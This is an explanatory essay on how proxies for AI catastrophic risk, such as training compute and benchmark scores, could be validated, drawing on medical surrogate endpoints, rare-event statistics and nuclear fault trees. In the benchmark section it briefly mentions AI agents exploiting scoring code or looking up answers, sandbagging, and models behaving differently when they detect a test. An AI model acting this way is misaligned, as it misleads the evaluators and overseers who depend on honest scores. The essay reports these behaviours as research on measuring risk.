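# Validating measurable proxies for AI risks while capabilities change

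## What a risk proxy is and what would validate it

A risk proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk people cannot measure directly. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of heart disease. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the risks are mostly catastrophes that have not happened, such as terrorists building a biological weapon with an AI model's help, criminals using an AI model to cripple a power grid, or AI systems escaping human control. Because nobody can directly measure the probability of such events, the companies that build the most capable models and the governments that regulate them look at the computation used to train a model, its scores on standard tests (benchmarks), or how much it helps people with a task in a trial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), highly consequential decisions about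 releasing models rest partly on such tests, although the tests' validity can be difficult to judge.

Validating a proxy means showing that it tracks the risk it stands for. Psychologists and medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the concepts below come from their work.

### From computation to harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung define risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The outcome is the harm itself, counted in deaths or lost money. Risk can be high for years before any harm occurs, so a few years without an accident cannot show that it was low.

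A model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up well and it tries. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a model may be able to break into a company's network but almost never do so unasked. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, holds that evaluators need to know which dangerous things a system can do and then how prone it is to do them. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. For example, a model that can recite a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the book.

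These quantities form a chain, from the easiest to measure to the one that matters:

training compute → pretraining loss → benchmark score → capability → uplift → harm

The arrows show the direction of inference, which can differ from the direction of causation. For example, an evaluator infers a model's capability from its score, even though the capability produces the score.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, but Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this happens only when developers increase the model size, data and compute in the right ratios. Two models with the same compute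 can therefore differ in loss. Loss is also an average over every kind of text, so it can hardly show a sharp gain on one rare and dangerous kind of problem, and it doesn't measure the effects of the later training stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

Between a benchmark score and a capability lies another gap. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score on a single question as

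φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the model's true ability on the question, s(x) a shift due to the wording, r(h) a shift due to settings such as how much randomness the evaluator allows, g(c) a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and ε random noise. Averaging over more questions shrinks ε. It does nothing about a shift that every question shares. The errors can go either way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) documents AI agents that reached correct outputs by looking up the benchmark's answers or exploiting the scoring code, which inflates scores. Models can also deliberately underperform in a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and then the score understates what they can do.

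Whether a capability yields uplift depends on what the user could do without the model and whether they can use its answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the malicious tasks that a person and a model accomplish together, since tests of the model alone miss what emerges over a long exchange. Whether uplift leads to harm also depends on other factors. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. When a model causes harm on its own, there is no user to uplift, so the model's propensity replaces uplift in the chain from capability to harm.

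Errors build up quickly along the chain from score to capability to uplift to harm. If each correlates at 0.9 with the next, the relations are linear and the errors at the three links are independent, then the score correlates with harm at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. At 0.7 per link, the correlation falls to 0.34. Compute comes even earlier in the chain than the score, so its correlation with harm would be lower still.

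Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can measure it, and even forecast it, before a model exists. A threshold is a value of a proxy at which a rule or commitment requires some action. Koessler and colleagues base their scheme of thresholds on the trade-off between convenience and closeness to harm. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" and would use compute thresholds, which the EU's AI Act already contains, only as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. They would make capability thresholds the main trigger for extra safety measures, because capabilities are closer to harm and still fairly easy to evaluate. A risk threshold states the acceptable risk directly, for example that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. US aviation has a rule of this kind, under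 which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours.

In principle, risk thresholds are the right basis for decisions. Koessler and colleagues judge AI risk estimates too unreliable for that, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then act mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting them this way requires a risk model, which maps the pathways from risk factors to harm and should indicate the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. When the paper was written, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and seldom how likely it was to do so. Because a capability threshold depends on the risk model used to set it, the risk model needs validating too.

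### Kinds of validity

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a company's safety policy as an instrument for measuring catastrophic risk, which is unobservable. Her main case is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It assigns a safety level based on test results, the deployment setting, and the findings of red teams, people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses. The measurement is reliable if different evaluators would arrive at the same level, and valid if that level reflects the actual risk. Evaluators could therefore agree on a level that is wrong. Kasirzadeh also points to risks that the policy would miss by design, such as several models that are each below the danger threshold but exceed it in combination.

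Construct validity, one of several kinds of validity, is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked in safety-benchmark data for a single trait, the tendency to decline harmful requests. It found that several separate dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one, so a single score on such a test does not measure a single trait.

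Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things give distinct results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, which shows poor convergent validity. The accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, showed poor discriminant validity because its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. A higher BBQ accuracy may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

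Predictive validity is how well a measurement taken now predicts a later outcome. For a risk proxy, that outcome has to be a harm. AI research has weaker examples, in which some test results predict others. Kearns estimated models' underlying capabilities from public leaderboard results and used those estimates to predict scores on tests left out of the estimation, with smaller errors than an earlier method.

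External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. It suffers when models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently from how they would in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as increasingly likely.

None of these properties is a fixed feature of a test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) states that validity depends on the claim that a score supports, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. A benchmark may be good enough to rank two models but useless for showing that either is safe to release.

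### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine faces the same difficulty, but it has a supply of outcomes to study, which AI governance lacks. Trials that measure deaths need many patients and many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or cholesterol, instead. Later trials sometimes do count deaths, which lets researchers check whether the surrogate was reliable.

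The standard definition comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A variable is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Let x be the treatment, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ the rate at which the true endpoint, say death, occurs at time t. The central criterion is

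λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Prentice requires that among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate is the same whichever treatment they had. The surrogate must also be informative about death, so that λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t).

The reasoning is short. A group's overall death rate is the average of the rates at each value of the surrogate, weighted by how many patients have that value. If the treatment cannot alter the rate at a given value, it can change the average only by moving patients from one value to another, and that movement shows up in the surrogate. (Prentice also has to exclude the awkward case in which such movements cancel out exactly.)

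The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers a proposal to judge breast cancer screening by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease. It must also be strict enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they were screened, and these requirements conflict. A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be an adequate surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be adequate for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates, and a later guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited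 practical use.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when doctors rely on a surrogate without this check. People often develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias although no trial had shown that they saved lives, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

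The trial then tested survival. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, so the drugs had worked in every participant by the surrogate measure. After ten months on average, according to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients taking them died that way, against 16 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the relative risks as 3.6 for arrhythmic death (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 for death from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial early and could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

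Extra beats were correlated with death both before and after the trial. But the correlation came from patients whose hearts differed by nature, so doctors could infer little from it about patients whose hearts a drug had altered. "A correlate does not a surrogate make," Fleming and DeMets conclude. They describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail. It may be a symptom that is not on the causal path to the outcome. The disease may kill by several routes, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may work by a route that does not affect the surrogate. Or the treatment may have unforeseen effects unrelated to the disease, which they consider the most important case. Cholesterol is a larger-scale example. Across 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and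 overall mortality rose by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin, which also lowers cholesterol, cut total mortality by 30%.

However strongly a surrogate correlates with an outcome, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, as Baker and Kramer (2003) prove in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. In an example with invented numbers, colon polyps are the surrogate for colon cancer. Without treatment, 40% of people have polyps and one in ten of those people develops cancer, so 4% get cancer. A drug reduces the share with polyps to 30%, but mainly by removing harmless ones. One in five of the remaining carriers develops cancer, so 6% get cancer. The drug reduces polyps but increases cancer, even though every cancer in both groups began as a polyp.

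Prentice extended the criterion from treatments to any exposure or characteristic, so it can be applied to AI. Let x be the model's generation and S its benchmark score. The criterion then requires that models with the same score have the same rate of harm, whatever their generation. Drift, a change over time in the relation between a proxy and the risk it stands for, violates this condition. Training newer models on material that resembles the test would raise their scores more than their capability, so they would do less harm than older models with the same score. A new skill that the test does not cover would instead lead them to do more harm at the same score.

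### The argument against validation in advance

These pieces combine into an argument that a proxy for catastrophic AI risk cannot be validated ahead of the catastrophe by correlation.

1. Validating a proxy requires observing both the proxy and the outcome.
2. Severe AI outcomes are few or absent.
3. Past cases inform future ones only if the relation between proxy and outcome is stable.
4. Changes in capability make that relation unstable.

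Therefore correlation alone cannot validate a proxy in advance.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to block validation today. Premises 3 and 4 explain why waiting may not help, because by the time outcomes have accumulated, they will concern models that nobody uses any more. Waiting is also risky. The *Singapore Consensus* discusses what the first International AI Safety Report called the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless, but measures that wait for clear evidence may come too late.

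Each premise can be disputed, some more easily than others. The claim that validation requires observed outcomes looks too strong, since aviation engineers work to a limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours without waiting for crashes. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends similar techniques, including probabilistic risk assessment and the mapping of causes, for AI harms that have not yet occurred. Knowledge of mechanism can partly replace data, but how far is uncertain. Prentice asks for an argument from mechanism as well as data, and the mechanism behind the heart drugs had seemed convincing. A more modest reply is to test each link in the chain separately, for example by checking in a trial whether a score predicts uplift. Only the last link, from uplift to harm, would then lack direct evidence.

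The requirement of stability is the hardest of the four to reject. Baker and Kramer find that every statistical method they examine for using surrogates requires the relation in earlier studies to closely resemble the relation in the new one. If researchers could predict accurately how the relation would shift, they could correct for the shift and still draw the right conclusion, but Baker and Kramer write that this is seldom possible in medicine. The stability required also depends on the purpose, since a coarse filter can still work despite drift that would ruin an estimate of expected deaths.

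The claim that capability change makes the relation between a proxy and harm unstable is a factual one, and it may be true of some proxies and not others. Compute is the proxy with the most causal links between it and harm, so its relation to harm can change in the most places. A measure of uplift has fewer links, though attackers' skill and the strength of defences can still change. The speed of change also matters, because a relation that changes slowly can be measured again before it has changed much.

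How scarce outcomes are depends on which harms are counted. No AI system has caused a pandemic, but lesser harms and near misses do occur, and Koessler and colleagues suggest using data on both to set capability thresholds. Such data help only if small and large harms have the same causes. For example, evidence that a tool makes petty fraud cheaper may be of little use in predicting attacks on a power grid.

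## Why there are too few harmful events to test a proxy against

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that regulators fear, so researchers have no such events to correlate a proxy with. The absence might still be informative. If developers have released many powerful models without a catastrophe, the risk per model may be small, and statisticians can calculate how small.

### What a clean record can show

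When n independent trials produce no events, the chance of an event per trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), an article for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a surgeon has done a new operation 30 times without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 10%.

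The derivation is short. If the chance per trial is p, then n trials in a row pass without an event with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose that developers have deployed 30 frontier models for a year each without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of about 10% per model-year (the exact figure is 9.5%). If the risk were 10%, another 30 model-years would bring at least one catastrophe with a probability of about 96%. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours equals one in 114,155 aircraft-years, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk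 Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). To show from a failure-free record alone that it meets this limit, an airline would need about 340,000 aircraft-years.

Counting in smaller units doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would bound the risk at three in a billion per conversation, which still allows up to three expected catastrophes in the next billion conversations. Likewise, 30 model-years without a catastrophe would bound the risk at 10% per model-year, which allows up to three expected catastrophes in the next 30 model-years.

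A Bayesian analyst combines the record with a prior, an estimate of the risk made before seeing the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates when no events have occurred. With 30 clean model-years, a prior that treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 3.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1.6%. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting real knowledge into the prior. But if that knowledge suggests a risk of around one in 1,000, and the analyst gives it the weight of 1,000 earlier trials, 30 clean model-years only move the estimate to about one in 1,030. That record is enough to rule out a catastrophe from every second model, but it can hardly help regulators with a distinction they care about,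 between a risk of one in 100 and one in 10,000.

The calculation above treats the 30 model-years as repeat trials with the same chance of disaster, but that chance changes as models become more capable. Early language models could not have helped anyone much with a weapon, so their harmless years are not evidence about models that can. If only the last three model-years involved dangerously capable models, only those three count as trials, and the upper bound is 63%. The trials are also not independent, because every model on the market is exposed to the same criminals, laws and defences. And a year may be too short for a trial. An attack that takes three years to prepare would not show up in the first year after a model's release, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws the model.

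Biological weapons are a partial exception to the shortage of data. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But this bound applies to the conditions of those years, and capable models did not exist for most of them.

### Why almost any two AI series correlate

Even if harms start to accumulate and rise along with a proxy, the correlation would be weak evidence for the proxy, because nearly everything about AI has been rising, including compute, benchmark scores, the number of users, press coverage and reported incidents. Any two series that rise over the same years will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

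Economists have known since 1926 that two unrelated series can correlate strongly because both trend over time. Yule showed that year that the share of marriages held in the Church of England correlated at about 0.95 with the death rate, as both were falling. In *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, Wu, You and Zou (2016) measured how often such trends produce false alarms. They generated pairs of unrelated series, each a straight upward trend plus random noise, and ran a standard significance test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 50 observations per series, the test raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of the 10,000 runs. When they added time to the regression as an explanatory variable, and corrected where necessary for noise that carries over from one period to the next, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%.

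The invented scores and incident counts below cover six years and show what removing a trend does. The last two columns give how far each value lies above or below the straight line that best fits its series.

| Year | Benchmark score | Incidents | Score minus trend | Incidents minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 | +1 | −5 |
| 2 | 27 | 25 | −3 | +7 |
| 3 | 42 | 30 | +2 | +4 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | +2 | −4 |
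| 5 | 57 | 35 | −3 | −7 |
| 6 | 71 | 55 | +1 | +5 |

The raw scores and incident counts have a correlation of 0.92, but the values in the last two columns have a correlation of exactly zero. Knowing that a year's score was unusually high for its date therefore doesn't help predict whether its incident count was too.

A zero correlation after subtracting the trends does not prove that the score is a bad proxy. If rising capability causes harm, and both rise smoothly, subtracting the trends also removes the evidence for the link. To separate cause from coincidence, an analyst needs enough years in which capability jumped or stalled. With six years of data and a fitted trend, the remaining correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

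Series can also wander without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus a random step, and two independent random walks often seem strongly related. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that this problem remains with rank correlations, which discard the growing magnitudes and use only the order of the values. As the walks get longer, the standard deviation of Spearman's rank correlation around zero approaches about 0.47, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary correlation coefficient. The usual test for 2,000 observations treats anything beyond 0.044 as significant, so it declares nearly all unrelated pairs related. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the result to distance correlation, a measure designed to detect curved relationships.

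Comparing different models in the same year would avoid the trend, but there are few independent models to compare. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, and each company's models share data, methods and staff. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m the number per company and ρ the correlation between models from the same company. Fifty models from five companies, with ρ at 0.8, are worth about six independent ones. The comparison has another flaw, too. Companies put the strongest safeguards on the models that score highest on dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards work, those models may do no more harm than weaker ones, and a good proxy will look useless because people acted on it.

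### The dispute over reference classes

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. A set of past cases that an analyst judges similar is called a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. They say the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and past accidents are a good guide to drivers. Similar cases are harder to find for wars and treaties, though a country leaving the euro can still be compared with other failed negotiations or currency changes. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps with the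 main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A reliable theory could substitute for past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate the risk of a large one by extrapolating from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system, but they see no comparable theory for technological progress and politics.

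That leaves the judgment of forecasters. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

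A forecaster could greatly exaggerate every rare risk and still have an excellent record, so a good record is little reason to trust someone's estimates of rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They differ on only one event in a hundred, and the penalty for saying 1% instead of something smaller on those events is tiny. Telling the two apart confidently by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which many forecasting contests use, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

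Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who dismiss a risk as negligible are also estimating it, only less openly, and that governments plan for nuclear escalation despite having hardly any precedents. Forecasts can also be useful even while they are changing. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while commentators still disagreed in print. And people who disagree about extinction can make testable predictions about the years before it. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to a large AI-enabled attack on a power grid within a decade and another gives 1%. An attack would favour the first forecaster's view of the world by 80 to 1, and a decade without one would favour the second's by about 5 to 1.

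The last reply is the most useful for validating proxies, because it replaces one unobservable event with several observable ones. It does not show that the extinction estimates are reliable, since a forecaster could be right about the power grid and wrong about every later step. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of intermediate steps, and they favour predictions of benchmark results and economic effects.

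Looking for more reference classes has not settled the matter. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combined many of them in different ways and produced starting probabilities of human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff sees this as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation. A sceptic can point out that the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom. In practice, the two camps disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI development, so they do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But if the estimates are as poor as they argue, the estimates cannot show that the risk is low either.

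### Survivorship

A record without catastrophes can also mislead, because people can only look back on histories that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads scientists to underestimate the risk of natural disasters that could have ended humanity.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It occurs with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that contain people to study them, the share with an eruption is

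PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, eruptions strike 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth and leave survivors on 50 of those 500. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 50 (9%) have had an eruption. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot support any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

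Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) disputes this conclusion. Survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal disasters are rare, and Thomas argues that this cancels the bias. Suppose, using the numbers above, that a planet's inhabitants have survived ten periods with one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50% or 9%. Given that they survived, a single eruption in the record favours 50% by about 4 to 1, because few planets with more eruptions still have inhabitants. But surviving ten periods favours 9% by about 170 to 1. Together the evidence favours 9% by about 40 to 1, the same as if they had tossed a coin of unknown bias ten times and seen one head.

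The reply looks right for a long record like this one, but the dispute matters little for AI either way. A disaster that killed a million people would leave billions to record it, so Q would be close to 1 and the bias would almost vanish. Ćirković and colleagues focus on asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, and say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about hazards that people create. Survivorship bias could affect only the evidence on the most extreme AI risks. Capable models have existed for only a few years, so their record would be weak evidence about those risks even without the bias.

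### Estimating a disaster from its parts

Nuclear engineers also have too few disasters to estimate their probability by counting them, so they break a disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

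A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling might fail if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump fails one time in 50, independently of the other, both fail one time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004. If the probability of losing power is 0.0006, the cooling fails about one time in 1,000.

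An event tree starts with an initial event and branches wherever a safety system works or fails. Suppose a major pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The cooling then fails with probability 0.001, which damages the core, and the containment building fails with probability 0.1. Multiplying along the worst branch gives one large release of radiation per 10 million reactor-years. Engineers can estimate this without anyone having seen such a release, because they have plenty of the data they need on pipes and pumps.

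The estimate is weak because it assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of the pump failures come from something that disables both pumps at once, such as a flood, the pumps fail together about six times as often as simple multiplication would predict, and the estimated rate of large releases roughly triples. A tree also leaves out every accident its builders did not think of.

Accident precursors provide a partial check. A precursor is an incident that goes part of the way to a disaster, such as a pipe break after which the cooling works. Suppose a group of reactors has run for 2,000 reactor-years with two pipe breaks and no core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of core damage of one in about 670 reactor-years. If each break had a 0.001 chance of ending in core damage, the two together count as 0.002 of an accident, which gives an estimated rate of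 one per million reactor-years. The precursors therefore make a much more precise estimate possible, provided that the 0.001 is right. They also show whether pipes break as often as assumed in the event tree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed operating incidents in this way since 1979.

Murray and colleagues have adapted the approach to AI. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds at every step, and the damage if it does. The product of these factors is the expected harm per year. They estimate each factor first without AI and then with a model of a given capability. Researchers can then test whether a proxy, such as a benchmark score, predicts a specific quantity, such as the chance of success at one step.

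The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump fails, but Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list the failures in advance. Many estimates therefore cover only the scenarios someone has modelled. They give a lower bound on the total risk, but a regulator who wants assurance that a model is safe needs an upper bound.

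Independence is a worse assumption for AI than for pumps, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about three times in 10,000. If a better model doubles the chance at every step to 40%, the whole attack becomes 32 times as likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models still treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the dependence is laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

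How well the method works also depends on the risk. Analysts have at least some losses to count for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control. Analysts could still draw the tree for that risk, but they would have to guess the values for most of its branches.

### Checking a risk model without the disaster

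Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance counted validation among the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but AI risk modellers have no record of catastrophes. Near misses and precursors could be used instead, as they are in the nuclear industry, but nobody has documented them well.

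The participants did not resolve the problem, but they proposed partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies each input to see how much the estimated risk changes. If doubling an uncertain number hardly changes the estimate, an error in that number matters little. Another is to ask different experts for the inputs and see whether the same factors matter most each time. These checks can expose a fragile model, but they cannot show that a stable one is correct, because a model can give stable results even if it omits the most likely path to disaster.

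Partial validation tests part of the risk model against measurements, such as the uplift that an AI system gives to novice hackers. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the model's own estimate before feeding it into the model, because once modellers have adjusted the estimate to fit the trial, its agreement with the trial is no longer evidence for the model. This is the best of the proposals because it can prove the model wrong. However, the trial covers only uplift at one step for one group of people, and doesn't show how many real attackers there are or what they will try.

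Experiments that withhold AI from some participants may also soon be the only way to measure uplift. Measuring uplift requires a baseline of how well attackers do without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to disappear from real-world data as AI becomes part of ordinary work in ways that are hard to see.

When modellers lack data, they ask experts, but experts also struggle to give informed estimates when they have nothing to calibrate against. Few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity in depth, so some researchers have begun to use language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can become circular, because the tool estimating the risk is the same type of system as the one being assessed.

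### What incident databases can support

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues compare them with reporting schemes in aviation and cybersecurity, but note that participation is voluntary and that the databases are not interoperable, so their records are hard to combine.

The entries are also incomplete. According to Jackson and colleagues, reports often confirm that something happened without recording which tools were involved or what the AI system did. It can be hard to tell whether the AI or its user was responsible for the result. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, so a modeller who tests predictions against past losses may reach a different conclusion with each source. Developers also have reasons to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures.

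These records are good enough for some purposes. One well-documented case proves that a type of harm is possible, and a detailed one can show which steps an attacker took and correct a modeller's imagined scenario. But the records cannot yet be used to estimate a rate of harm, because the databases lack a denominator, such as the number of people who tried to misuse a model. A rise in reports may reflect more harm, more users or more journalists looking for stories, which is the same confusion of trends as in the invented dataset above. Correlating yearly totals from such a database with benchmark scores would therefore not validate the benchmarks as proxies for harm.

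A useful record of near misses would include what someone tried to do, which model they used, how far they got, and what stopped them. With enough such cases, an analyst could estimate the chance that an attempt that reaches each stage will cause harm, as nuclear engineers do with pipe breaks. AI companies have much of this information in their logs, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to share it. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but these laws may not cover near misses. The workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral recipient because companies hesitated to give data directly to their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for people who report in good faith.

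## Why a proxy's relation to risk changes as capabilities change

Even a complete record of near misses would cover only the models in use at the time. It can guide decisions about later models only if the relation between a proxy and harm stays the same or changes predictably. Growing capabilities can disrupt that relation in four ways: developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, the step that holds attackers back changes, models become too capable for the tests to measure, and validation studies take so long that newer models have already overtaken the ones studied.

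### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute more than any other proxy for AI risk. For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 AI chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 counts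 the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, as well as the main training run.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

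Proposals for international treaties often set even lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The thresholds differ partly because the policies have different aims. Some of these proposals would reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory, while the EU only asks companies to take precautions. Nobody knows precisely how much compute makes a model dangerous, either.

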